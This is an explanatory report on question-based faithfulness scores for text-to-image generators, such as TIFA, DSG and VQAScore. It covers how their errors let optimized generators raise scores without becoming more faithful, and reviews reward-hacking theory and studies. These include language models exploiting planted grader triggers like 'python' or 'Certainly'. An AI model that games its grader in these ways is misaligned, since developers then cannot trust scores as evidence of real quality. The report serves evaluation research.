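# Gaming question-answering based faithfulness scores for generated images

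## How an image is scored by asking questions about it

A text-to-image model, or generator, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 or Imagen, produces an image from a written prompt. People judge the image by how good it looks and by whether it shows what the prompt asks for, which researchers call faithfulness. A good-looking image can easily be unfaithful. For example, given the prompt "a black dog chasing a white cat", a generator can return a sharp, well-lit picture of a white dog asleep beside a black cat.

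Faithfulness scores based on question answering are an automatic way to check whether an image matches its prompt. Software turns the prompt into one or more questions, a vision-language model (which takes images and text as input and produces text) answers them from the image, and a formula turns the answers into a number. Researchers introduced these scores in 2023 and use them to rank generators, pick the best of several images and train generators. A generator trained on a score can also learn to exploit the score's mistakes, getting higher scores without matching prompts any better. This is usually called gaming or reward hacking.

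Faithfulness needs its own measure because the standard measures of image quality don't take the prompt into account. One of the most common, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, so a generator could ignore its prompts entirely and still score well. Human raters can judge faithfulness directly, but they are expensive at scale, as Lin noted in *VQAScore* (2024), an article for general readers.

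In *What You See is What You Read?*, Yarom, Bitton and colleagues (2023) gave a workable standard for ratings and scores: an image matches a text when it accurately shows every detail in the text. The image may also contain things the prompt doesn't mention, since no prompt describes everything in a picture. For example, a horse watching from behind a fence doesn't count against the dog-and-cat picture.

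### CLIPScore and its limits

Before question-based scores, most papers on generators reported CLIPScore. CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. Each network reduces its input to a single vector, called an embedding. Training pulled the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushed the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the closeness of the two vectors into a score:

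$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(\mathbf{c}, \mathbf{v}),\ 0)$$

Here **c** is the text vector, **v** is the image vector, and the cosine measures how closely they point in the same direction. The factor of 2.5 only stretches the scale, because the cosines ranged in practice from about 0 to about 0.4 and Hessel and colleagues wanted a score from 0 to 1.

CLIPScore was built for the reverse task, judging a machine-written caption of an existing photograph, and did it well. In one test, each true caption was paired with a copy in which one noun was wrong, such as "bicycle" in place of "motorcycle". CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score 87.2% of the time.

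A wrong noun is easier to detect than a mistake in who is doing what to whom. "A black dog chasing a white cat" and "a white cat chasing a black dog" contain the same words, and pictures of the two scenes contain the same animals in the same colours. If the text vector records little more than which words occurred, CLIPScore cannot tell which caption fits which picture. Researchers call such a vector a "bag of words".

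Winoground is a set of hand-made puzzles that test whether a method can distinguish captions by word order. Each puzzle has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and a method passes only if it matches both captions and both images correctly. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) reported that CLIPScore passed 7.8% of the puzzles. Guessing passes 16.7%, and people pass 85.5%.

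Lin attributes the weakness to CLIP's training, in which the model had to pick out each image's caption from a small number of unrelated ones. Recognising the main objects was usually enough, so CLIP had little pressure to encode who did what to whom. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) uses the term "binding" for the missing ability to link an attribute to the object it belongs to. As its title indicates, the failure appears when CLIP matches text against images, not within either one alone. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reviews further work in which CLIP also did badly on spatial relations, negation and counting.

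CLIPScore is also hard to interpret. Cho, Hu and colleagues point out in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2023) that a score of 0.3 is low for a realistic image but high for pixel art. A poor score for the dog-and-cat picture also doesn't show whether the dog, the colours or the chase went wrong.

### TIFA: the share of correct answers

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) suspected that the single vector caused the problem, so *TIFA* (Text-to-Image Faithfulness evaluation with question Answering) splits the prompt into small checks instead.

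A language model (GPT-3 in the original paper) first reads the prompt along with fifteen worked examples. It then lists the prompt's elements, which this report calls atoms. Each atom is a single checkable object, attribute, count or relation. The running example has five atoms: dog, black, cat, white and chasing. For each atom, the model writes two questions, each with answer choices and an expected answer. If the image is faithful, the answer to one question is "yes" ("Is the dog black?") and the answer to the other is the atom itself ("What colour is the dog?").

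Language models sometimes write bad questions, so UnifiedQA, a text-only question-answering model, is used to filter them. It reads the prompt and answers each question twice, once freely and once from the answer choices. A question is kept only if the chosen answer matches the expected answer and the free answer has a word-overlap score above 0.7 with the expected answer. This removes questions that the prompt doesn't answer. When Hu and colleagues had people check 1,000 of the remaining questions, only 7 were unreasonable. Their benchmark, TIFA v1.0, has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, or about 6.3 per prompt.

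Only now does the image come in. A vision-language model, the answering model, receives the image and each question and picks one of the choices. The score is the share of questions on which its pick equals the expected answer:

$$\text{TIFA}(T, I) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\hat{A}_i = A_i)$$

*T* is the prompt, *I* is the image and *N* is the number of questions. *A*ᵢ is the expected answer to question *i*, and *Â*ᵢ is the answering model's answer. The term in the sum is 1 when the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

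For simplicity, this example uses one yes/no question per atom: Is there a dog? Is the dog black? Is there a cat? Is the cat white? Is the dog chasing the cat? Suppose the generator draws a white cat chasing a black dog, and the answering model makes no mistakes. The first four answers are "yes" and the last is "no", so the image scores 4/5.

That is a high score for a picture that gets the point of the sentence backwards. The score is high partly because the formula gives every question equal weight. It also depends on how the language model writes the questions, not only on how the other model answers them. In an example from Lin and colleagues, TIFA turns "parent pointing at child" into two questions, one about who is pointing and one about who is being pointed at. With two such questions about the chase, the same picture would fail both and score 4/6.

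Suppose the generator leaves out the dog and draws only a white cat. The answering model correctly answers "no" to "Is there a dog?" and to the question about the chase, but it answers "yes" when asked whether the dog is black. With the two correct "yes" answers about the cat, the image scores 3/5, although it contains only two of the five atoms.

### DSG: questions that depend on one another

Cho and colleagues collected real examples of such answers. For the prompt "A car playing soccer, digital art", an answering model answered "no" to "Is there a car?" and then "yes" to "Is the car playing soccer?" Such contradictions were more common with weak generators, which leave out objects more often. Cho and colleagues blamed the procedure more than the answering model, because the second question should not be asked if the car is missing.

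Their remedy, the Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), is named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, who analysed a sentence's meaning as a collection of elementary propositions. To build the graph, a language model breaks the prompt into atoms, rewrites each atom as a yes/no question, and lists which questions depend on which. In the running example, "Is the dog black?" depends on "Is there a dog?", "Is the cat white?" depends on "Is there a cat?", and the question about the chase depends on both animals being there.

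The answering model's replies then pass through one rule. If the answer to a parent question is "no", all the questions that depend on it count as "no" too, whatever the answering model replied. Write *a*ᵢ = 1 for a "yes" to question *i* and *a*ᵢ = 0 for a "no". Then:

$$s_i = a_i \prod_{j \in \text{parents}(i)} s_j, \qquad \text{DSG}(T, I) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

In the picture without a dog, the "no" to "Is there a dog?" overrides the mistaken "yes" about the dog's colour, so the score falls from 3/5 to 2/5.

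| Question | Cat chases dog | No dog: answers as given (TIFA) | No dog: answers as DSG counts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | yes | no | no |
| Is the dog black? | yes | yes (wrong) | no |
| Is there a cat? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is the cat white? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is the dog chasing the cat? | no | no | no |
| **Score** | **4/5** | **3/5** | **2/5** |

Cho and colleagues also tried removing the dependent questions from the count instead of counting them as failures. For the dogless picture, this leaves three questions, two of them answered "yes", and the score rises to 2/3. An image would then score higher for missing an object that is described in detail in the prompt. Counting the dependent questions as failures is closer to what human raters do when they follow instructions. Hu and colleagues had told their raters that if an object is missing, its attributes and activities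 also count as missing, but they didn't include this rule in TIFA's formula.

With PaLI, Google's answering model, the rule raised the share of individual answers that matched human answers from 65.2% to 73.8%, but it hardly changed the correlation between the scores and people's overall ratings of the images. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) combined the same answers with and without the rule and found that its effect varied with the answering model. The rule also does not correct a mistake at the top of the graph. If the answering model takes a shadow for a dog and answers "yes" to "Is there a dog?", the question about colour counts, and a wrong "yes" to that question too brings the picture to 4/5 under both DSG and TIFA.

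DSG also improves the questions. Cho and colleagues wanted each question to cover a single fact, and no two questions to cover the same one, since a duplicate gives one part of the prompt double weight. Experts who checked the questions for 30 prompts found that 78.5% of TIFA's covered a single fact and 65.4% were free of overlap, compared with 96.5% and 97.5% of DSG's.

Even with both properties, DSG can mark down a faithful image, because it counts "yes" as the right answer to every question. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) calls this the fixed-YES assumption. If the prompt is "a white cat and no dog" and the language model writes the question "Is there a dog?", a faithful image loses a point when the answering model correctly answers "no". In the paper's multiple-choice test with negated captions, DSG picked the right caption 34.7% of the time using a current answering model,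 Qwen3.5-27B. The paper's own score, Depict, has the model answer each question from the image and again from the prompt alone, and rewards agreement between the two answers.

Figurative language causes a related problem. If a prompt describes a lawyer as a shark in the courtroom, an actual shark in the image is a mistake. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) introduces a benchmark for such prompts. It still scores images by question answering, but one of the four multiple-choice questions for each prompt gives credit when the figurative object does not appear.

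### VQ2 and VPEval

TIFA and DSG are decomposition scores, which split the prompt into several questions and combine the answers. Two more appeared in May 2023, after TIFA and before DSG.

VQ2, from Yarom and colleagues, first picks out phrases in the prompt that could serve as answers, then uses a language model to write a question for each. A filter similar to TIFA's removes the bad pairs. VQ2 then combines each remaining question and answer into one yes/no question, such as "is on some grass true for what are the girls sitting on?" The wording is clumsy, but this format worked better than the alternatives that Yarom and colleagues tried. The score is the average probability that the answering model gives to "yes", so it reflects how confident the model is in each answer.

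In *Visual Programming for Text-to-Image Generation and Evaluation*, Cho, Zala and Bansal (2023) objected to relying on one answering model for everything, because such models are bad at counting and at reading lettering. Their score, VPEval, uses a language model to write a short program for each prompt. The program calls an object detector to find, count and locate things, a text reader for any lettering in the image, and a question-answering model for the rest, and then averages the results. For the running example, the program would probably use the detector to check the two animals and the question-answering model to check the colours and the chase.

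### VQAScore: one question about the whole prompt

Lin and colleagues went the other way and dropped decomposition. Their VQAScore puts the entire prompt into one template: "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability that the answering model assigns to the answer "Yes":

$$\text{VQAScore}(I, T) = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid I, q(T))$$

where *q*(*T*) is the template with the prompt filled in. A score of this type, with one question and a probability for an answer, is a single-question score.

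They had two complaints about decomposition. The first was that language models break up complicated sentences badly. For "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", DSG produced questions such as "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?", and a picture with the two moods swapped could pass both. The second was that hard yes/no answers lose information that probabilities keep. LLaVA-1.5, a popular answering model at the time, answered "yes" to 80% of the DSG questions on Winoground whose correct answer was "no". A model with a strong yes-bias, the habit of answering "yes" whatever the image shows, may still give "yes" a higher probability for the right image than for the wrong one.

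Lin and colleagues also trained their own answering model, CLIP-FlanT5. Unlike in most vision-language models of the time, the question can influence how the network processes the image, so the network can process the same picture differently for a question about colour than for one about position.

With CLIP-FlanT5 as the answering model for all three scores, VQAScore passed 46.0% of the Winoground puzzles, TIFA 16.0% and DSG 9.8%. Ties may explain some of this gap. Five yes/no answers allow only six possible scores, so two images often tie, and Winoground counts a tie as a failure. Results with newer models fit this explanation. When Ramos and colleagues reran the comparison with Qwen3.5-27B, DSG passed 44.5% and VQAScore 75.5%. Soft-TIFA, a decomposition score that uses a probability for each question, passed 64.8%, though its questions also differed from DSG's. VQAScore, which asks a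 single question, still led, but the better answering model had raised DSG almost to VQAScore's 2024 result.

The VQAScore for the picture of a cat chasing a dog can't be worked out by arithmetic, because it depends on the answering model. A good model would put the probability of "Yes" near 0, since the statement is false, but a model that detects only a black dog, a white cat and some running might put it near 1. TIFA and DSG fix in advance how much each error lowers the score, while VQAScore leaves this to the answering model. A TIFA score of 4/5 also comes with a list of answers that shows which check failed, whereas a VQAScore of 0.6 comes with no such list.

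### Three uses of a score, and what counts as gaming

The oldest use of these scores is ranking image generators. Developers run several generators on a fixed set of prompts and compare their average scores. According to Lin, Google DeepMind evaluated Imagen 3 this way using VQAScore.

Generators produce a different image on each run, so a user can also request several and keep the one with the highest score. This requires no access to the generator's inner workings. Lin describes doing it with as few as three candidates from DALL-E 3.

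When the score is used as a reward in training, an algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring images more likely. Hu and colleagues called this feasible for TIFA in 2023 because scoring an image, at about 1.6 seconds, took much less time than generating one. Saxon and colleagues list training rewards among the likely uses of faithfulness scores, along with systems that rewrite a user's prompt until the image scores well.

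All of these scores contain errors, but many of the errors do little harm when the scores are used to rank generators. Cho and colleagues compared three generators using DSG, with PaLI as the answering model. Variants of Google's Imagen and Muse scored 83.9% and 83.4%, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 80.5%. When people answered the same questions, the scores were 66.2%, 63.1% and 59.1%. PaLI's scores were too high by 18 to 21 points, but the gap was similar for all three generators, and the ranking stayed the same. This is ordinary measurement error, since nobody had built or adjusted the generators using PaLI's mistakes as a guide.

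Gaming, by contrast, means raising a score by exploiting its errors while the quality that the score stands for stays the same or falls. The earlier picture of a lone white cat deserves 2/5 but gets 3/5 because the answering model wrongly calls an absent dog black. If that happens now and then, it is noise. But the mistake may be more likely when something else in the picture is black, such as a gate or a parked car. If someone then trains the generator on TIFA scores, cats beside black gates will get more reward on average than cats on plain lawns, so training will make such pictures, and therefore the mistake, more common. The average score for this prompt will climb from 2/5 towards 3/5, even though the pictures still have no dog.

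This can happen without intent or training. A person who generates fifty images and keeps the one with the highest score also favours images for which the answering model's mistakes raise the score. A score can also rise because the images have improved, for example when training teaches the generator to draw the missing dog.

This distinction matters when interpreting studies of a score's accuracy. Hu and colleagues examined the questions that images failed under TIFA, and compared the answers of their preferred answering model, mPLUG, with human answers. Fewer than 25% of those failures came from errors by the answering model; in the rest, the image was wrong. That is reassuring for ranking generators. But because the analysis started from failed questions, it left out the errors that optimization can exploit, in which a wrong answer matches the expected one and the image gets credit it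 does not deserve. Showing that a generator has exploited these errors requires a second measurement besides the score, usually new human judgments of faithfulness from before and after the optimization.

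## Why optimization finds a score's errors: the theoretical case

A generator can exploit a faithfulness score only where unfaithful images can score high. With question-based scores, this can happen in four ways.

The language model may leave part of the prompt out of its questions. Cho and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to match DSG's questions for 160 prompts with atoms that people had listed. The questions covered 96% of the atoms, so a generator can ignore the other 4% without lowering its score. If the missing question is about the chase, the generator can draw the dog and the cat standing side by side, which is easier. VQAScore doesn't have this gap, since its one question contains the whole prompt.

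A question can also be badly worded. One prompt asked for a sign saying "no dogs", and the question was whether the sign says "no dogs". Human raters answered "no" for one image because they took the question to mean only those words, while PaLI answered "yes". A generator could raise its score by covering the sign in text that includes the right words. People disagree on the answers to other questions, such as "is the art elegant?", so training will favour whatever look gets a "yes" from the answering model.

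Even a good question gives a wrong score if the answering model mistakenly says "yes". PaLI answered "yes" to almost any question about lettering if the image contained any text, and its answers matched people's on only 13.7% of such questions. A generator trained on those answers could get a "yes" for printing any words, so it might never learn to spell.

Averaging can hide a decisive failure even when the question-answering model answers every question correctly, as in the example of the cat chasing the dog. Easy and hard atoms count equally, so a generator can learn to draw the animals and their colours perfectly, never learn which animal chases the other, and stay at 80%.

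A better answering model reduces only the wrong answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models that a grader marks against a rubric, a list of criteria. A stronger grader made fewer mistakes in applying the rubric, but the trained model could still win on the listed criteria while losing on overall quality, because the rubric left out things like factual precision and conciseness.

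### Why selection favours upward errors

An image's score, *r̃*, is its true faithfulness, *r*\*, plus an error, *e*. Choosing or rewarding images with a high *r̃* therefore favours both a high *r*\* and a high *e*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to compression, because a score maps many different outputs to the same number. The reversed chase and a correct chase with a grey cat both get 4/5, so training on the score does not favour the second.

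Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which the error is pure noise, independent of true quality, and both follow a normal distribution. If the noise averages zero and the mean quality is *μ*, then the expected true quality at a score of *s* is:

$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid \tilde r = s] = \mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\text{Var}(r^*)}{\text{Var}(r^*)+\text{Var}(e)}$$

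Suppose the variance of true quality is three times that of the noise in the score. An image that scores 0.2 above average is then, on average, 0.15 better in true quality. The score exaggerates the gain, but stricter selection still yields better images on average. For true quality to fall, the errors must behave differently, for example by growing as images become less like those on which the score was accurate.

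### What counts as hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare policies, meaning ways of behaving; here, a policy is a generator with particular settings. Let *J*₁ be a policy's average true reward and *J*₂ its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies *π* and *π*′ satisfies

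$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, somewhere among the possible policies, a move that raises the proxy lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because it can't earn more reward by doing less good. Rewarding it for only the attic is unsafe, because cleaning the attic alone then earns more than cleaning the other two rooms. In this example, omissions are harmless if everything left out matters less in total than any single rewarded room. A missing question about a minor detail may meet that condition, but a missing question about the chase probably doesn't.

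The main theorem sets a much stricter condition. If every policy that acts partly at random is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Considering only policies that already do well doesn't loosen this condition.

An example with three images shows why the condition is so hard to meet. Suppose a faithful image deserves 1 and scores 1, the reversed chase deserves 0.4 but scores 0.8, and an empty lawn deserves 0 and scores 0. The score ranks all three correctly. But a generator that always draws the reversed chase averages 0.8 when it deserves 0.4, while one that alternates between faithful images and empty lawns averages 0.5, as it should. The worse generator therefore gets the higher score. To rank generators correctly, a score has to get the differences between images right as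 well as their order.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this condition too restrictive to be useful and argues that hacking should be defined as true reward falling below a set threshold. Skalse and colleagues themselves say that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, since training may never come across the harmful policies. So the theorem means that practically no faithfulness score can be guaranteed safe from gaming, but it doesn't predict that a particular generator will game a particular score.

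### How a score can double while faithfulness stands still

Suppose 30% of a generator's images are faithful, and faithful images get full marks 90% of the time while unfaithful ones do 10% of the time. Then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of all images get full marks, and about 21% of those are unfaithful. Now suppose training leaves the share of faithful images at 30% but changes the unfaithful images so that 60% of them get full marks.

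| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful images | 30% | 30% |
| Faithful images that get full marks | 90% | 90% |
| Unfaithful images that get full marks | 10% | 60% |
| **All images with full marks** | **34%** | **69%** |
| **Unfaithful share of those** | **21%** | **61%** |

The pass rate has doubled, but the generator is no better. If unfaithful images still passed only 10% of the time, a pass rate of 69% would mean that about 74% of the images were faithful. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether 74% or 30% of the images are faithful.

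The grader hasn't changed either, but its accuracy fell from 90% on the first batch to 55% on the second, because accuracy also depends on the images. Something similar happens with text. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automated checkers for language models, cites a checker that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

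Choosing among images from an unchanged generator is safer than training it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that if a user picks at random from the candidates that pass, the chance that the pick is correct rises with the number of candidates towards a ceiling, which is the share of passing candidates that are correct. In the example, the ceiling is 79% before training, a large improvement on 30%, but only 39% after training.

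The ceiling is much lower for prompts that are hard for the generator. If only 1% of its images are faithful and the pass rates are the same as before training, about 92% of the images with full marks are unfaithful. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this pattern for computer programs. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, and programs that pass the tests for the remaining hard tasks are more likely to be wrong.

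### Random errors and errors that training can find

An error rate alone is a poor guide to what training will do. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a pass/fail reward with random errors and finds that the direction of learning depends on the pass rate of correct outputs minus the pass rate of incorrect ones. If the difference is positive, training improves the model; at zero the model drifts, and below zero it gets worse. In the example above, the difference falls from 0.8 to 0.3, so under this theory training would still improve the model, but more slowly. Experiments partly support this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model trained with false-positive and false-negative rates of 30% reached a peak unit-test reward of 0.869, against 0.892 with rates of 5%, though each setting was run only once.

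That analysis assumes that every wrong output has the same chance of passing. If some kinds pass more often, training can produce more of them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model learned arithmetic tasks from a grader with a planted flaw. When the word "python" was enough for a wrong answer to pass, the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. Exploitation depended on how much reward the trigger earned and how often the model already produced it by chance. For an image generator, the trigger could be the black gate that leads the question-answering model to answer that a missing dog is black.

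### The rise and fall of true quality

The best-known measurements of how optimization can lower true quality come from language models. Gao and colleagues needed far more human judgments than they could afford, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which answers the large model scored higher. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models, either by picking the best of *n* answers or by reinforcement learning, and tracked both the smaller models' scores and the gold reward.

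The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the reward under optimization kept climbing. These curves fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimized outputs have moved from the original model's. The constant *α* reflects the early gain in gold reward, and *β* reflects the loss that grows with *d*. In the best-of-*n* curve, the gold reward peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so they withstood more optimization.

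For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Keeping the best of 3 outputs gives 0.43, the best of 50 gives 2.9, and the best of 60,000, the largest number tested, gives only 10. Reinforcement learning can reach higher divergences because each update starts from the last one. But it needed more divergence than best-of-*n* for the same gain or damage, so the two methods can't be compared by divergence alone.

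*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a gold model of 70 billion parameters and fits a new law that also accounts for how much preference data the small reward models were trained on. Its experiments, too, use language models and a synthetic judge. A faithfulness score usually relies on an answering model that wasn't trained to predict such a judge's preferences, so its errors may follow a different pattern. The rise and fall is a reasonable hypothesis for image generators, but the constants don't carry over.

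### Does asking several questions protect the score?

Splitting a prompt into separate questions seems like a natural defence. Suppose five of the prompt's atomic claims are false of an image, and the answering model wrongly answers "yes" to each with a probability of 30%. If these errors are independent, the model misses all five false claims with a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. With a single question and the same error rate, it would accept the image 30% of the time.

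But a generator rarely needs five wrong answers. The reversed chase has only one false atom, so one wrong "yes" gives it full marks. TIFA and DSG also give partial credit. With five questions, each wrong "yes" can add a fifth of a point, and training can find these gains one at a time. DSG's dependency rule makes this harder, but only when the answering model detects that an object is missing.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are roughly independent, but all five answers come from the same model looking at the same image. Suppose the model wrongly answers "yes" 90% of the time on a fifth of the images, perhaps cluttered ones, and 15% of the time on the rest. The average error rate is still 30%, but the chance that all five answers are wrong rises from 0.24% to about 12%. If training leads the generator to produce only cluttered images, that chance rises to 59%.

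Yes-bias makes each wrong "yes" more likely, and where its strength varies from image to image, it also makes errors on the same image correlated. These errors all raise the score, so averaging doesn't cancel them. Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *What makes a good metric?*, point out that the expected answers in TIFA, VPEval and DSG are mostly "yes" or the first choice, so a program that always gave those answers would score highly without seeing an image.

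The closest evidence on how strongly an answering model's errors about one image correlate comes from work on text. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had language models score separate traits of the same essay and measured the halo effect, the tendency of one judge's trait scores to correlate more than the essay explains. The average correlation was 0.26, though the result depended heavily on the calibration method. *Multi-Crit* (2025) found that asking a vision-language model about all criteria at once can make its verdicts more alike. TIFA and DSG avoid that particular problem by asking each question separately.

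Using several answering models would help less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine language models were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. So decomposition probably makes it harder for a thoroughly wrong image to get full marks, but it does little to stop a nearly right one from getting them.

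### How soon the harm exceeds the gain

We cannot determine from theory alone when to stop optimizing. Finding the peak of Gao and colleagues' curves requires measuring *α* and *β* for the particular score and generator, which takes a trusted second judgment of the images. Gupta and Joshi note that the mathematics of random errors has not yet been matched by a similar theory for errors that a model can learn to trigger. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) observed gaming of image rewards in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, where generators earned rising rewards for images with duplicated limbs and distorted objects.

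The timing can vary widely even in similar experiments. Among the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, one planted eight biases in a judge of language models. Training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two. In another study, five of ten training runs collapsed, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

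## Agreement with human raters

Researchers who propose a faithfulness score usually defend it by showing that it agrees with human ratings of the same images. They mostly report this agreement as a correlation. Spearman's ρ, the most common kind, is 1 when the score and the ratings put the images in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Pearson's correlation also depends on how far apart the values are.

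### The original studies

Hu and colleagues tested TIFA on 800 images, which five generators produced from 160 prompts each. The newest generator was Stable Diffusion 2.1. Each image's human score was the average of two ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well it matched the prompt. With mPLUG as the answering model, TIFA's correlation with the human scores (ρ) was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. With ViLT, the weakest of five answering models, it was still 0.49.

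Cho and colleagues tested DSG with the same prompts and generators. With PaLI answering the questions, DSG reached a correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.43 for TIFA's questions. But with InstructBLIP, TIFA's questions did slightly better, at 0.46 against 0.44. With a model that both papers call mPLUG-large, though they cite different papers for it, Cho and colleagues got 0.35 for TIFA, far below the original 0.60. A correlation for TIFA therefore means little unless the models used in it are named.

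Lin and colleagues preferred to evaluate VQAScore by pairwise accuracy, which measures how often the score and the raters agree on which of two images is better, or that the two are tied. On TIFA's images, pairwise accuracy was 71.2% for VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 and 54.1% for CLIPScore. When VQAScore and DSG both used LLaVA-1.5, their accuracies were 66.4% and 54.3%, respectively.

Lin and colleagues also used three sets of images that people had labelled simply as matching or not. They measured AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct image above a randomly chosen incorrect one. On DrawBench, one of the three sets, VQAScore reached 85.3% and DSG 78.8%, while CLIPScore was no better than chance at 49.1%.

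These results are for models from 2023 and early 2024. The generators often left out whole objects, and errors that large are easy to notice.

### GenAI-Bench: harder prompts

TIFA's prompts are short, averaging about ten words. For *GenAI-Bench* (2024), Li, Lin and colleagues asked professional designers for 1,600 prompts of the kind they use at work. About half involve only objects, attributes, scenes and simple relations. The rest also involve counting, comparison ("more people standing than sitting"), telling similar objects apart, or logic (negation and words like "every").

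Six image generators and four video generators made images and videos from these prompts. Three people rated each result from 1 to 5, giving 38,400 ratings, 28,800 of them for images. The figures below are for images. VQAScore, DSG and VQ2 all used CLIP-FlanT5 as the answering model.

| Score | Pairwise accuracy | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 64.1% | 0.50 |
| PickScore | 57.1% | 0.35 |
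| ImageReward | 56.6% | 0.35 |
| DSG | 54.6% | 0.29 |
| VQ2 | 51.9% | 0.13 |
| CLIPScore | 50.8% | 0.16 |

PickScore and ImageReward, which don't use questions and were trained on people's choices between images, both beat the two decomposition scores on these prompts. VQAScore had a clear lead, but its ranking still differed from the raters' on more than a third of pairs.

VQAScore's agreement with human raters was weakest on logic. Li and colleagues list each generator's average human rating and average VQAScore for each skill. VQAScore ranked the six image generators in the same order as people did on counting, and came close on comparison. On negation, however, raters gave DALL-E 3 an average of 3.0, second among the image generators to Midjourney's 3.1, while VQAScore ranked it last at 0.46. ModelScope, an early video generator, got a VQAScore of 0.52 although its human rating of 2.6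 was the lowest of all ten generators. That comparison is rough because the video generators covered only half of the prompts. The answering model may overlook the "no" in a prompt, which would raise the scores of images that show the forbidden object and lower the scores of images that correctly leave it out.

A metric that agrees well with raters on average can still misjudge single images. Li and colleagues examined images on which VQAScore and the raters disagreed, and found that VQAScore miscounted large groups, missed small details and misread ambiguous phrases, for example taking "two shoes" to mean two pairs.

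### What a correlation can hide

A score can be inaccurate on single images and still rank generators well. Suppose one generator's correct average is 0.6 and another's is 0.7, and the score is typically off by 0.3 on an image, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Given one image from each, the score will often rank the wrong one higher. Over 1,600 prompts, however, the typical error in each average falls below 0.01, so the ranking is correct.

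Averaging doesn't remove errors that favour one generator. DSG with PaLI ranked three generators correctly overall but reversed their order on the 100 counting prompts. People's answers gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 48.0%, Imagen 47.0% and Muse 45.2%, while PaLI's gave them 70.4%, 72.1% and 72.5%. The gaps between generators are small enough that chance may have played a part. But Cho and colleagues also found that PaLI got about 40% of the counting questions wrong, so systematic errors could have contributed too.

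Correlations over images can be misleading because they usually pool images from many prompts. Every generator tends to do badly on a hard prompt, so a score that only detected hard prompts would correlate with the ratings but be useless for choosing the best of several images for one prompt. T2IScoreScore, a controlled test from Saxon and colleagues, avoids this problem by ordering images of the same prompt by their number of errors.

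The raters themselves also disagree. Studies report this as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.67 for TIFA's ratings and 0.72 for GenAI-Bench's image ratings. A standard formula from psychology, which assumes that raters make independent mistakes, gives a rough idea of what this does to the correlations. If single ratings correlate at *a* and each image has *k* of them, then a score that measured faithfulness perfectly would correlate with the average rating at about

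$$\rho_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{k\,a}{1+(k-1)\,a}}$$

Using alpha for *a*, this gives about 0.90 for TIFA, which has two ratings per image, and 0.94 for GenAI-Bench, which has three. Noise in the ratings therefore explains only a small part of the gap between TIFA's 0.60 and a perfect 1.

How much people disagree also depends on what they are judging. When Hu and colleagues had people answer TIFA's individual questions instead of rating whole images, alpha rose to 0.88. People still disagree about questions of taste, and many of Cho and colleagues' raters could not have known what a "Studio Ghibli" style looks like. For such prompts, there may be no agreed human judgment for a score to match.

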